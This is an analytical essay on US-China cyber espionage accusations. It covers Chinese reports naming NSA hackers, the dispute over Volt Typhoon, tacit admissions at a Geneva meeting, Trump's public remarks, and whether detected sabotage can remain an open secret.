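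CVERC also listed four addresses on American networks from which TAO allegedly controlled the intermediate machines, but it masked the last part of each. A company searching its own records would have to check 256 possible addresses for each one listed. The report places Foxacid in the United States in one passage and in Colombia in another. There may have been two installations, but CVERC doesn't say so.

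CVERC said that 13 people had attacked China directly from the United States. It also said it had more than 170 electronic documents and more than 60 contracts between the NSA's cover companies and American telecommunications firms, but it published none of the contracts. In the second report, it said it knew who the 13 were but did not name them. The state broadcaster later announced that investigators had identified the people responsible through samples of Second Date (covered in SCMP's *Beijing says it uncovered US National Security Agency operatives behind cyberattack*), but it didn't name them either.

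In the first report, CVERC named only one American official, Joyce, and included his date of birth, high school and degrees. Naming him revealed little, because he had given a public talk as the head of TAO in 2016 and by 2022 was the NSA's director of cybersecurity.

### The Harbin wanted notice

Chinese police went further in 2025, after the northeastern city of Harbin hosted the Asian Winter Games in February. On 15 April, Harbin police announced on the social network Weibo that they were looking for three Americans (CGTN, *China seeks arrest of 3 U.S. citizens over Winter Games cyberattacks*, 2025). They named Katheryn Wilson, Robert Snelling and Stephen Johnson as TAO agents, whom they accused of attacking the Games' information systems. *3 US agents wanted with reward for involving in cyberattacks* (Yuan, 2025) adds that the police were offering a reward.

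The police also accused the three of repeatedly attacking critical infrastructure and companies, including the telephone network equipment maker Huawei, according to the Reuters article *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents* by Chen, Master and Lee. The police said the University of California and Virginia Tech were involved as well. That claim calls for particular caution because, in CVERC's own account of the Xi'an case, TAO hid behind servers it had hijacked at universities. A university's address in the records may therefore only mean that the university was another victim.

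An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) noted that the police did not explain how they got the three names or where they thought the three people were. The police may have been protecting a source, but without an explanation, readers cannot check whether the three work for the NSA. American prosecutors' charges against Chinese hackers usually include some of the evidence linking a computer to a person, such as email accounts or payments.

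The claim that the hackers used artificial intelligence is weaker still. Cui's *Police hunt three NSA agents over cyberattacks* (2025), in the state-run China Daily, reported that AI had "most likely" assisted them and called this unprecedented. The idea is plausible. Antiy's *2025网络安全威胁的回顾与展望* (2026), a yearly review by a Chinese security company, describes hackers who once used AI mainly to write malicious code and now use it to help plan and run whole operations. But the volume of attacks alone is poor evidence of it. CVERC counted more than 270,000 attacks from abroad on the Games' systems, but that total depends on what counts as an attack, and an automated scanner like QTFY's could get through that many tasks in a few hours.

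It is also unclear what the notice could achieve. NSA hackers are unlikely to travel to China, though they might have to avoid countries that would hand them over. Publishing their names, if they are real, is probably the larger penalty, because an exposed officer is harder to use abroad. The NSA would also learn that someone in China has identified its staff. The notice does the agency almost no harm if the names are wrong.

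Chinese agencies have named Taiwanese officers in the same way. In March 2025 the MSS identified four members of a Taiwanese military cyber unit, and in June police in Guangzhou offered rewards for 20 people they accused of hacking for Taiwan. Those notices may worry their targets more, because Beijing considers Taiwan part of China and its people subject to Chinese law.

### Who does what

A Chinese accusation usually involves several organizations. In one case, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an went to the police, who opened a case and announced it. 360 and CVERC then did the technical work. CVERC is affiliated with the Ministry of Public Security, according to Research Professional News' *Report alleges US National Security Agency infiltrated Northwestern Polytechnical University networks*, so the police and the technical centre are in the same part of the government. State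 media published the findings the same day, with the Global Times citing "relevant departments".

The Harbin case followed a similar order, except that the local police made the main announcement. 360 says it took part in the analysis that pointed to TAO and "relevant personnel".

The MSS works more independently. In mid-2023 it opened a public account on WeChat, China's main messaging app, and began publishing stories there about captured spies. It has since made its own hacking accusations, including one in October 2025 that the NSA had broken into the centre that keeps China's official time.

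Much of this copies American practice. The Harbin notice resembles an FBI wanted poster, and its reward resembles the State Department's offers. In October 2026 the department offered $10 million for information on the whereabouts of Zhang Yu, Xu Zewei's co-defendant (Greig, 2026, *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese 'Hafnium' hacker*). CVERC's technical reports serve roughly the same purpose as a joint advisory. Both governments tend to name front companies and give the hours when the hackers worked.

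The Chinese accusations don't go through a court, which is the main thing they lack compared with the American ones. Harbin's police accused three people by name in their own notice, without a grand jury or a judge. No allied government signs the Chinese reports either. CVERC credited unnamed partners with helping in the university case, placing them in "Europe and South Asia" in the first report and in Europe and Southeast Asia in the second.

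Private American companies such as Mandiant can name hackers before their government does, but SentinelOne found that some Chinese security companies now coordinate their reports with government agencies and state media. 360's agreement with CVERC therefore isn't independent confirmation. The coordination also suggests that Beijing has more control than Washington over whether an intrusion becomes public, and such control helped make silence possible in Korea.

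Western researchers mostly see the campaign as a way to influence opinion. Cary says in Dark Reading's *China's Dogged Campaign to Portray Itself as Victim of US Hacking* that China hopes to change how the world thinks about Chinese hacking. An article from DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, describes the new accusations as counter-narratives that shield China's own hackers. These researchers may be right about the main purpose, but the accusations could serve it even if the attacks were real.

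### Accusations in 2026

Several Chinese accusations followed in 2026, most of them vaguer than the Harbin notice. On 27 August, the day after the Justice Department announced its action against QTFY, *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) quoted an unnamed expert who traced two hacking groups to the United States. NightEagle has allegedly stolen secrets since 2023 from Chinese companies in artificial intelligence and other fields. UTG-Q-020 allegedly broke into government contractors in 2025 and used them to reach large numbers of office computers. 360 told Feng that it had identified 60 foreign hacking groups, and blamed "North American" ones for several attacks on infrastructure in 2025.

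The Ministry of Commerce made the next accusation, and this time it could quote an American official. Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA, had said that Chinese companies in artificial intelligence, semiconductors and biotechnology were legitimate targets for espionage. On 11 September the ministry demanded that the espionage stop and accused Washington of double standards, as reported in Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). The United States has traditionally objected to stealing secrets for the benefit of companies, so spying on companies for the government doesn't necessarily contradict its position.

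Other notices that year did not accuse a government. In September the MSS and other agencies described break-ins at a research institute, a government office and a company, all of which had neglected their antivirus software. Thieves had sold the institute's data. 李 (2026) reports in *首度承認大量重要數據被駭! 公網伺服器「裸奔」運行 中國國安部公布3案例*, written for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, that the agencies blamed foreign hackers, and in one case "anti-China hostile forces", but no particular state. The agencies evidently wanted other offices to update their software, which did not require naming anyone.

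None of these announcements named an American hacker. It is unclear whether Chinese agencies had no new names or chose not to publish them.

### How good the evidence is

Cary's study, which SentinelOne published a year before the Harbin notice, is the best-known criticism of the Chinese evidence. Cary found that Chinese reports up to early 2023 mostly repeated leaked American documents. In 2023 one industry association reviewed more than a decade of American hacking and cited nearly 150 sources, fewer than a third of them from Chinese security companies. After that, in Cary's view, the agencies stopped trying to provide technical support for their claims. In July 2023 the Global Times, supposedly relying on a report by CVERC and 360, said that Americans had hacked the sensors of an earthquake monitoring centre in Wuhan. Seven months later, neither CVERC nor 360 had published the report.

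Lina Lau, an Australian security researcher who has investigated Chinese hackers, was more impressed by the Chinese reports on the university, which she brings together in inversecos' *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China's lense*. She thinks Western investigators could learn from how 360 compared large amounts of data over a long period to work out when people were at the keyboard, which she says is not standard practice in the West. But she warns that no independent source has confirmed the allegations, and she would have liked to know how the team examined routers, which keep few records.

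Lau and Cary disagree less than it may seem, because Lau describes how the investigators say they worked, while Cary asks what evidence they have given others to check. Cary's verdict is slightly too harsh for the university case, since the technical details Lau lists include a digital fingerprint of a Second Date file. A company can use the fingerprint to recognise an exact copy of the file on its own machines, but not to confirm whether or when CVERC found the file at the university.

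Pekingnology took the Chinese reports as independent confirmation of NSA tools that *Der Spiegel* had described in 2013, but to Cary, the resemblance to leaked tools looks like copying. The original files, with records of where and when they were found, could help settle the question. CVERC said in September 2022 that it intended to release samples from its wider investigation.

Cary suspects that secrecy laws prevent Chinese companies from publishing such data. A notice from August 2026 partly fits this explanation. According to 华侨网's *構成重大威脅！中國發現一批境外惡意網址和IP，涉美、德、荷等國* (2026), a national notification centre listed malicious web addresses in the United States, Germany and other countries in full, without blaming any government. So Chinese agencies can publish usable data about ordinary malicious software, but they seem to withhold it when they accuse the NSA.

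Chinese officials answer that the United States doesn't prove its accusations either. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 27 August that the American statement about QTFY "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong". American agencies do hold back their best evidence, and an FBI affidavit describes records that the public usually can't inspect. But Lin's reply doesn't fit the QTFY case well, because the advisory gave outsiders a good deal to check.

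The detail also made an exaggeration easier to catch. The News International's *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over 'state-sponsored' charges* (2026) reported that the Justice Department revised its statement two days after the announcement to make clear that the well-known organisations in it were targets. CVERC's readers can find oddities in its reports, such as the hacker at work before dawn, but they have much less to compare the reports with.

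China's general charge that Americans hack its institutions is very likely true. The NSA exists partly to break into foreign networks, the leaked tools were real, and a university that does military research is an obvious target. CVERC's account of what TAO did at this university is plausible but unconfirmed, and the case against the three people in Harbin rests almost entirely on the word of the police.

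## Denial, silence and partial admission

China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation about QTFY one day after the Justice Department made it. When the MSS accused the NSA of breaking into China's official time centre in October 2025, the NSA would neither confirm nor deny it. Beijing and Washington usually answer in one of these two ways. A government can also accuse its accuser, offer another explanation of the evidence, hint in private that the accusation is true, or admit it in public.

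### What a rival can infer from each answer

If a government denies every accusation of hacking, its accuser learns almost nothing when it also denies breaking into a water company. A specific denial is more informative because others can check it. For example, a guilty government takes a risk if it says that a named officer had already left the army. Some scholars think that even denials hardly anyone believes can be useful to governments.

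A government that responds with a counter-accusation reveals something about what it has detected. The accuser may learn that the other side has found one of its operations, or which kind it minds most. An alternative story, such as blaming criminals, has to fit the published evidence, and outsiders can test it. A government that goes to this trouble presumably wants to persuade outsiders too.

A government that doesn't answer an accusation may be guilty, or innocent but unwilling to discuss its spies, or it may think the charge too silly to answer. Intelligence agencies often decline to comment on any accusation, true or false. If the NSA denied only the false ones, people would take its silence about the others as an admission. A rival therefore learns something mainly when an agency that usually stays silent responds.

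A tacit acknowledgement is an indirect and usually private admission. The other side understands it, but the speaker can still disown it. The victim learns who was responsible, and perhaps why, and can keep this from its own public, which it could not do after an open admission.

### Beijing's standard reply

Lin Jian's answer about QTFY combined a blanket denial with a counter-accusation, according to the official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on August 27, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). He said that China opposes hacking and fights it by law, that it also opposes political disinformation, and that Washington was "slinging mud at China under the pretext of cybersecurity". He then called the United States a "hacking empire" and accused the NSA of attacking the time centre to prepare for "potential large-scale destructive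 operations". He ended by asking for talks on an equal footing. He did not mention the company in Nanjing, the seized domains or any of the victims in this answer.

Much of this reply is formulaic. Six weeks earlier, a reporter had asked Lin about intrusions into the Paraguayan government's systems, which Paraguay and the United States had linked to China. In China Military's *China firmly opposes U.S. using "cybersecurity" to smear China* (2026), Lin gives nearly the same reply, including the remark about fighting hacking by law. The two cases have little in common, so the wording probably didn't depend on the facts of either.

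For years, Chinese officials answered such accusations simply by pointing to a lack of evidence, according to Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, in *China's attribution strategy has changed; it's time for us to catch up* (2025). When Tokyo police accused the PLA of breaking into Japan's space agency and about 200 other organisations, a spokesperson replied that Japan had no proof and was smearing China. Weber thinks Beijing began going on the offensive in 2021 and now spends far more on promoting its own version of events.

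Beijing's reply also depends on who makes the accusation. Weber finds that when Taiwan, Japan or Germany accuses it alone, Beijing still ignores or denies the accusation. When one of them joins the United States, Beijing responds with a campaign of counter-accusations. After the joint statements about Microsoft Exchange in 2021, for instance, it told the accusers that they did not represent the international community and brought up alleged CIA hacking of Chinese aerospace and internet companies. Weber guesses that the United States is so well known for hacking that an attack on its credibility also damages its partners' credibility.

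Two replies from 2026 fit this pattern. In the Paraguay case, Lin accused the United States of "systemic global cyber attacks" and warned other countries not to act as its accomplices. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast on its own that China would very probably use AI routinely in hacking by 2028. Mao Ning, another spokesperson, called this speculative and said Britain wanted a pretext to hold back Chinese AI, according to Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026). Mao had a better case than usual for complaining about missing evidence because Britain was predicting future attacks.

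### Two stories about Volt Typhoon

Beijing put much more effort into answering one American accusation. In May 2023 Microsoft and the agencies of five English-speaking countries accused Volt Typhoon of working for the Chinese state. In 2024 CVERC and its partners published three reports in reply.

For the first report, *Volt Typhoon* (2024), CVERC collected the digital fingerprints of 29 files that Microsoft and the five governments had listed. It found 13 of them on VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Those 13 files led to five internet addresses, all of which VirusTotal also connected to Dark Power, a criminal gang that locks its victims' files and demands a ransom. CVERC eventually found the same five addresses in a report on the gang by the American security company ThreatMon, underneath the picture on the back cover. CVERC concluded that Volt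 Typhoon was more likely a gang than an arm of the Chinese state.

CVERC also argued that American officials had exaggerated a Chinese threat to get cybersecurity funding, and that security companies had joined in to win contracts. The heads of the main American cyber agencies had testified about Volt Typhoon in Congress on 31 January 2024, five days before the deadline for the president's budget. The administration later asked for a record $13 billion for cybersecurity at civilian agencies.

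CVERC's technical argument is weak. CVERC noted that the five addresses were related to many other attacks. An address may belong to a popular service that all kinds of programs contact, so two groups that share it may have nothing else in common. The dates also fit poorly, since ThreatMon first observed Dark Power in January 2023, whereas Microsoft traced Volt Typhoon's activity back to mid-2021, as Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2024) recounts. A gang that wants a ransom has to announce itself, but the hackers Microsoft described took great care to stay unnoticed. Weber says CVERC misrepresented the research of ThreatMon and of Trellix, another American company.

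CVERC did have one fair complaint, which was that Microsoft and the five governments had called the hackers Chinese without publishing how they knew.

Chinese diplomats adopted the story anyway. HITB's *China urges U.S. to immediately stop cyberattacks against China* reports that Lin Jian repeated it at a briefing, and Weber notes that China's representative raised it at a United Nations working group in July 2024.

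The same month, CVERC's second report went further and described Volt Typhoon as a disinformation campaign by American agencies. It said the campaign was partly meant to renew Section 702, a law that lets those agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. CGTN (2024) summarises the alleged plot in phases, in which officials frightened Congress into extending the law temporarily and then, by April 2024, for longer.

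In October, CVERC's *Volt Typhoon III* (2024) called the affair a "false flag" operation, meaning an attack staged to incriminate someone else. Its main evidence was Marble, an American toolkit for disguising malicious code, which can insert text in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Persian or Arabic. But the fact that such a tool exists doesn't show that anyone used it here. Volt Typhoon also worked largely with programs already installed on its victims' computers, which left little new code in which to plant false clues.

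CVERC's explanations are hard to reconcile. In April it treated the break-ins as real and probably the work of criminals, but by October it claimed that American spies had staged them. Weber found that state media kept promoting the ransomware story, and that CVERC had a report translated into German, Japanese and French for the first time. Foreign readers were probably a more important audience than Washington, where officials had their own evidence. American officials could infer from the campaign that Beijing found this accusation unusually damaging, though the general change in Chinese practice since 2021 may explain the effort just as well.

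### Washington's silence

In the August reply, Lin complained that the United States "has never made a response" about the time centre. A US official had responded in October 2025, though without substance, telling The Record that "NSA does not confirm nor deny allegations in the media regarding its operations" and that the agency concentrates on foreign threats to American interests. Nextgov/FCW's *China accuses NSA of multi-year hack targeting its national time systems* (2025) quotes the same sentence.

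The MSS said that the Americans had tried to pre-position themselves in a ground-based timing system, a backup to China's satellite navigation, in order to "disable and sabotage" it. The charge was serious because telephone networks, banks and the armed forces all depend on accurate time. The NSA's reply gave Chinese officials no indication of whether Washington considers such a system a legitimate target.

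In its October 2024 report, CVERC took American silence as a sign of guilt, complaining that the government, the press and Microsoft had all "remained silent" about its first two reports. It also complained that Robert Joyce, the former head of TAO, and several security companies had responded with mere quibbles. If Beijing treats both silence and an answer as proof, American officials have little reason to answer. They are also under little pressure to do so, because no ally of China and no private company backed the claim about the time centre, as The Record points out. Weber still wants Western governments to correct false technical claims at once, in a short statement that doesn't give the claims more publicity.

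American agencies can be just as quiet about attacks on themselves. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI-powered tool called Artex to break into systems that the CIA and FBI use. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), the White House, the FBI and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to questions, and CISA declined to comment. Raw Story's *Trump's boast comes back to haunt him amid alarming new revelations* (2026) adds that the CIA system was unclassified and held analysis of public information. A related break-in at the Department of Agriculture disrupted farm loan systems, which goes beyond copying files, though the disruption may have been accidental.

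For now, these breaches look like an open secret. Unnamed officials have told a newspaper whom they suspect, but no agency has publicly named a suspect. However, the story is only a day old, and investigators worked on QTFY for years before the government said anything.

### The meeting in Geneva

Chinese and American officials met in Geneva for half a day in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The Wall Street Journal described the meeting the following April, citing unnamed sources. According to *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025), Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry, indicated that the intrusions into American infrastructure resulted from American military support for Taiwan. The intrusions had affected ports, water utilities and airports, among other places.

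Some headlines overstated the remarks by calling them a confession. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a passage from the Journal in which a former American official described them as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the American delegation understood them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. No transcript is public, and listeners who already blamed China may have heard what they expected to hear.

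Still, according to Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, the tone of the remarks startled American officials, who were used to hearing their Chinese counterparts blame Volt Typhoon on criminals or tell them they were imagining things. The officials concluded that China wanted to scare the United States away from a war over Taiwan, as SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* reports. Pre-positioning can't deter anyone who doesn't know who is behind it, so for that purpose Beijing needed Washington, but not the public, to know its role.

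The meeting stayed secret for about four months. By April 2025 a new administration was in office, and some of those who attended may have had less reason to keep the exchange secret. Beijing then went back to denial. A reader's comment under Schneier's article quotes the Global Times headline, in which the foreign ministry dismissed the story as a "distortion of facts".

The leak did Beijing no obvious immediate harm, because the remark was vague enough to disown and the American government had already been blaming China for Volt Typhoon since 2023. But it could make the next such conversation harder, because a Chinese official who expects a private hint to appear in an American newspaper will probably give a vaguer one or none at all.

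### What Trump has admitted

President Trump has several times broken with the usual American silence about hacking China. In June 2025 the Fox News host Maria Bartiromo asked him how the United States could trust China when it had hacked the American telephone system and stolen American intellectual property. "You don't think we do that to them? We do," Trump replied, according to The Independent's *Trump leaves Maria Bartiromo speechless after suggesting US is hacking China*.

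Bartiromo raised the subject with Trump again in April 2026, after the FBI had described a Chinese intrusion as a "major incident". Raw Story's *Trump shrugs off cyber attack from foreign adversary* quotes the exchange. Trump said the two countries had long done it to each other and still did. When she asked for the date of the last American cyberattack on China, he answered, "I'm not going to tell you that."

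In May 2026, on the flight home from a summit in Beijing, Trump told reporters that he and President Xi Jinping had discussed cyberattacks, and that Xi "talked about attacks that we did in China". According to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026), Trump added that "we spy like hell on them too" and claimed to have told Xi that the Americans do a lot that China doesn't know about. A reporter then asked about Chinese access to power grids and water plants. Trump answered, "Well, you don't know that," and then called it "very possible".

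Trump admitted to spying and to "attacks" without naming an operation, a target or a date. He would not confirm the Volt Typhoon accusation, which American agencies had been making for three years, but he did not clear China of it either.

Trump's account of his talk with Xi gives only weak support to the suggestion in Defense One's *Trump says he and Xi talked US, Chinese cyberattacks, spying* (2026) that Xi tacitly confirmed what lower Chinese officials deny. Trump said Xi complained about American attacks, as Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian does in public. Trump told Xi that China was doing things to the United States as well, but didn't report Xi's reply. Xi's only public hint of humour about hacking came in late 2025, when South Korea's president joked about the security of a phone Xi had given him, and Xi told him to check it for a backdoor.

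Trump has continued to say that the United States spies on China. He said so in the Oval Office on 27 August 2026, the day Lin denied the charges about QTFY, according to the Russian agency RIA Novosti. In November, on another trip to China, he told Fox News from Shenzhen that the Americans "spy better than they do" but added, "I can't tell you what we do", as quoted in *'We Spy Better Than China'* (2026). Metro TV's *Menurut Trump, AS dan Tiongkok Saling Memata-matai* (2026) reports that he also said there was no point in asking Beijing to stop. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Says 'We Spy on China, They Spy on Us'* (2026) notes that no change of policy accompanied his remarks.

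Trump doesn't always play down Chinese conduct. In a prime-time speech in July 2026, he alleged that China had interfered in the 2020 election (Datoc and Quarshie, *Will Trump's primetime speech affect summit with Xi Jinping?*, 2026). But he then seemed reluctant to retaliate for the theft of voter files and said China was perhaps "a little bit different today", according to *Trump used to slam China* (2026).

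### What his officials want to tell China

Trump's officials talk very differently. In May 2025 Alexei Bulazel, the senior director for cybersecurity at the National Security Council, said of the groups behind the telephone and infrastructure break-ins that Washington had to find a way to communicate "that this is not acceptable". That October Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the United States had not done a good job of signaling this to China. CyberScoop's *While White House demands deterrence, Trump shrugs* reports both remarks, along with the views of former officials and academics on the difference between Trump's statements and those of his officials.

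Christopher Painter, the State Department's top cyber official under President Obama, thought that if the president treats hacking as normal, Beijing has less reason to believe an adviser who calls it intolerable. Michael Daniel, who held the top White House cyber post in the same years, was less concerned about the contradictions and doubted that anyone can deter espionage. Erica Lonergan of Columbia University agreed that threats against spying are hard to make credible, since the United States also spies and would not go to war over it.

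The two messages conflict less if they concern different conduct. CyberScoop found that Trump's officials worry more about Volt Typhoon, which could cause disruption, than about Salt Typhoon, which mostly spied. James Siebens of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expected Trump to respond forcefully to a destructive attack that killed people. On this reading, the president tolerates spying while his advisers try to rule out something worse. But Bulazel was answering a question about both groups. Only a firm answer about power and water would have drawn the line between spying and sabotage, and when a reporter asked Trump about them directly, he said that nobody knew. Beijing could take his answer as indifference, as politeness after a summit, or as an unwillingness to accept his own agencies' findings.

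### Which secrets the two governments share

Both governments know that they spy on each other and expect it to continue. Whether this is an open secret depends on whose spying is meant. The American president has acknowledged American spying so often that only the details remain secret. China still officially denies its own, but Washington keeps indicting people for it, unlike Truman, who kept quiet over Korea. The two governments tolerate a good deal of espionage while arguing about it in public.

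On pre-positioning, the Geneva remarks come closer to Carson's shared backstage. If the American delegates understood Wang correctly, Beijing let Washington know privately what it kept denying in public. But the United States did not stay quiet, as that arrangement would require. Washington had already accused China by name, its officials called the conduct unacceptable, and someone told the press about the meeting. Trump's "you don't know that" is the closest any of these episodes comes to a victim choosing to ignore an operation against it, and it came three years after the formal accusation.

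None of the episodes shows an agreement, even an unspoken one, to tolerate sabotage. Trump's talk of "attacks" is weak evidence of one, because Americans use that word for almost any break-in, and the attack Bartiromo asked about was an intrusion into government computers. If Trump's boast to Xi about things China doesn't know about is true, it refers to ordinary secret operations, which China can't choose to tolerate because it hasn't found them.

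## The view that public accusation rules out tolerated sabotage

Perhaps Washington and Beijing could no longer share an open secret about sabotage even if they wanted to, because so many people on both sides have the means and a motive to accuse the other country in public. The argument has four steps:

1. An act of sabotage stays an open secret only while the victim's government, like the attacker's, declines to acknowledge it.
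2. In both countries, much of the power to accuse now lies with organisations that gain from publishing: prosecutors, police, the MSS and private security companies.
3. Once an accusation is public, it creates political pressure and legal proceedings that leaders can't easily drop.
4. So if one country detects sabotage by the other, somebody will publish it and the government will have to respond.

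No single author makes this whole case. The first premise comes from the literature on open secrets. The political half of the third premise comes largely from Austin Carson, whose *Facing Off and Saving Face* describes the pressure to escalate after exposure as hard to resist. In the H-Diplo | ISSF roundtable, Jessica Weeks adds that voters may turn on a leader whose covert intervention leaks, because they feel the leader has evaded checks and balances. Weeks is discussing a government's own operations, but voters would presumably treat a president caught hiding a foreign attack on Americans no better. The legal half of the third premise rests on how American indictments and court orders work rather than on anyone's theory.

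The second premise has to be pieced together from several writers. Scott Collard, a US naval officer who contributed a chapter to Levite and colleagues, says that American companies don't always consult the government before they name a hacker. Reuters (2026) notes that exposing foreign spies can win a security company praise and publicity, which gives companies a reason to do it. There is less support for the premise in China's case. Weber and Cary both describe a surge of accusations from Chinese agencies, but they see it as a campaign that Beijing directs. If they are right, the MSS and the police now make accusations publicly, but the leadership still decides whether to make them.

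Carson himself draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the first and third premises. In his account, leaders keep quiet because of the pressure that follows exposure. The more a president fears that pressure, the more reason there is to stop anyone from publishing. The view that public accusation rules out tolerated sabotage therefore depends mostly on the second premise, especially on whether leaders can still stop the people who want to publish.

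### Who can publish without permission

Private companies now hold much of the proof, which was not the case in Korea. A security company that cleans up a client's network has its own copy of the evidence, and AI companies increasingly have evidence too. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) mentions that Anthropic found evidence of China using the company's AI model to run 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign. Amateurs can also gather evidence. Bellingcat, a group of researchers who mostly use public records, apparently unmasked the Russian agents who travelled to Britain to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal. According to newspaper reports that Winter-Levy cites, British officials learned of several of the group's findings only shortly before the public did.

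Allied governments are even harder to keep quiet, because hackers who hide behind hijacked devices in dozens of countries leave evidence in all of them. In April, three weeks before Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing, the NSA (2026) joined British, Australian and other agencies in publishing an advisory on Chinese-linked groups that use such devices. If Washington had declined to sign, the others could have published without it. That matters because, in Carson's theory, a government is more likely to keep a rival's secret when nobody else is exposing it. Weeks objects that this leaves unexplained why the others keep quiet.

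Some governments have reasons not to make public accusations. Chinese-backed hackers stole sensitive military data from the Philippine government, but Just Security notes that Manila made no official accusation against China, its largest trading partner.

Leaks are the third way governments lose control. The account of the Geneva meeting reached a newspaper within months. Before the Beijing summit, White House officials reportedly told agencies to avoid unnecessary confrontations with China, and this instruction leaked to the New York Times (Latin Times, 2026).

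Court filings constrain the government in a different way, because it can't quietly rewrite them. When the Justice Department (2026) corrected its overstated list of QTFY's victims, it changed the press release to match the sworn FBI affidavit, which it left unchanged. Vicens and Satter reported in *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese* (2026) that the department also added a note admitting the edits. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* that such corrections are rare in federal announcements about hacking.

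Nothing suggests that the department was trying to placate Beijing, but the correction suggests how hard a real retreat would be. To take back the accusation, the White House would have to contradict its own FBI agent in a case where reporters were already comparing the text line by line.

This constraint begins only when a court unseals the papers. The government investigated the QTFY case for years before publishing it. Financial News' *Ahead of Xi Jinping's Visit to the U.S* (2026) observed that publication came shortly before Xi was due in the United States. Had officials decided to wait another year, almost nobody outside the government would have known.

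The second premise also does not fully match the first, which concerns only official silence. A security company's report or a newspaper story makes a secret more widely known without ending the official silence, as happened in Korea. Winter-Levy says Carson expects governments to adapt to greater exposure by relying more on such open secrecy. Private publishers can end it only by creating so much pressure that the government makes an accusation itself. An indictment or a joint advisory does break the official silence, because the victim's own government issues it.

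### Whether publicity protects a rule

Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken a rule by showing how often others break it. A government that believes its rivals mostly comply has some reason to comply too, and it may lose that reason after repeated reports of violations.

This gives a victim of sabotage a reason to stay silent that has nothing to do with domestic hawks. Suppose most governments believe that the great powers don't wreck each other's power stations in peacetime. A president who discovered that China had done so might prefer to complain in private to preserve that belief. Carnegie and Carson's argument therefore counts against the view that detected sabotage will always become public, at least when the government decides whether to disclose it.

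If the victim repeatedly publishes anyway, people may come to regard sabotage, like hacking for information now, as something states simply do. Leaders might then find it easier to leave an attack unpunished. But they would be tolerating it openly, and the attacks would no longer be secrets of any sort.

Morgan Peirce, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues the opposite in CNAS's *The Cost of Silence on China's Cyber Aggression* (2025). She thinks silence makes hacking normal. President Biden told Xi in 2024 that he was concerned about the targeting of infrastructure, but the official summaries of their 2021 and 2023 meetings don't mention hacking. Trump appeared to say nothing about it to Xi in South Korea in October 2025, two weeks after the press reported a long Chinese intrusion into F5, a security supplier to American agencies and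 most of the country's largest companies. Peirce wants the president to raise the subject with Xi in person, because she doubts that warnings from lower officials count for much in such a centralised system.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Peirce mainly worries about what Xi will conclude from American silence, while the damage that Carnegie and Carson describe comes from everyone learning of the violation. A blunt private warning would address much of both concerns, but it wouldn't fully satisfy Peirce, who also thinks that secret retaliation won't impress Xi unless clear public statements accompany it.

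### The sanctions that Washington shelved

On 3 December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had halted plans to sanction the MSS over Salt Typhoon, the hacking of telephone companies. It reportedly did so to protect the trade truce that Trump and Xi had reached in South Korea on 30 October. Under the truce, Washington agreed not to impose 100 percent tariffs, and Beijing held off on requiring export licences for rare earth minerals and magnets.

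The newspaper relied on several American officials and other people familiar with the decision. Reuters' *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce* says that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report and that the White House didn't immediately respond. The Treasury declined to comment to Axios. Another official told Axios that the administration wanted good trade relations without compromising national security, but didn't deny the report.

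The story about the MSS relies on unnamed sources, but it is probably true because it fits other decisions by the administration. Before a meeting between the two presidents that was then planned for April 2026, the administration shelved a ban on China Telecom's American business and limits on selling Chinese equipment to American data centres, according to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*. In June, after the summit, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that, to avoid friction with Beijing, the administration had held off adding the AI company DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to an export blacklist, even though a panel of several agencies had approved adding them.

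However, it is a poor example of a withheld accusation, since CISA and its partners had already blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers in the joint advisory of August 2025. Washington seems to have withheld punishment instead. Axios wrote in December that the administration had yet to make any public response to Salt Typhoon, which either overlooks that advisory or counts only penalties as a response.

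So the case weakens the second premise slightly and the third considerably. American agencies and a dozen allies had publicly accused China, yet the president could apparently still decide that the MSS would face no penalty for the time being. The decision then leaked, and critics complained. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told Axios that it would be unfortunate if this was more than a short-term tactic. The truce still survived, and the presidents met in May.

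A pause is also easier to reverse than a pardon. Pearl noted that earlier administrations had often toned down their criticism of China during economic talks, and that indictments and visa restrictions remained available. A penalty can also be more useful before anyone imposes it. In 2015, news that the White House was considering sanctions prompted Beijing to send a senior security official to Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017).

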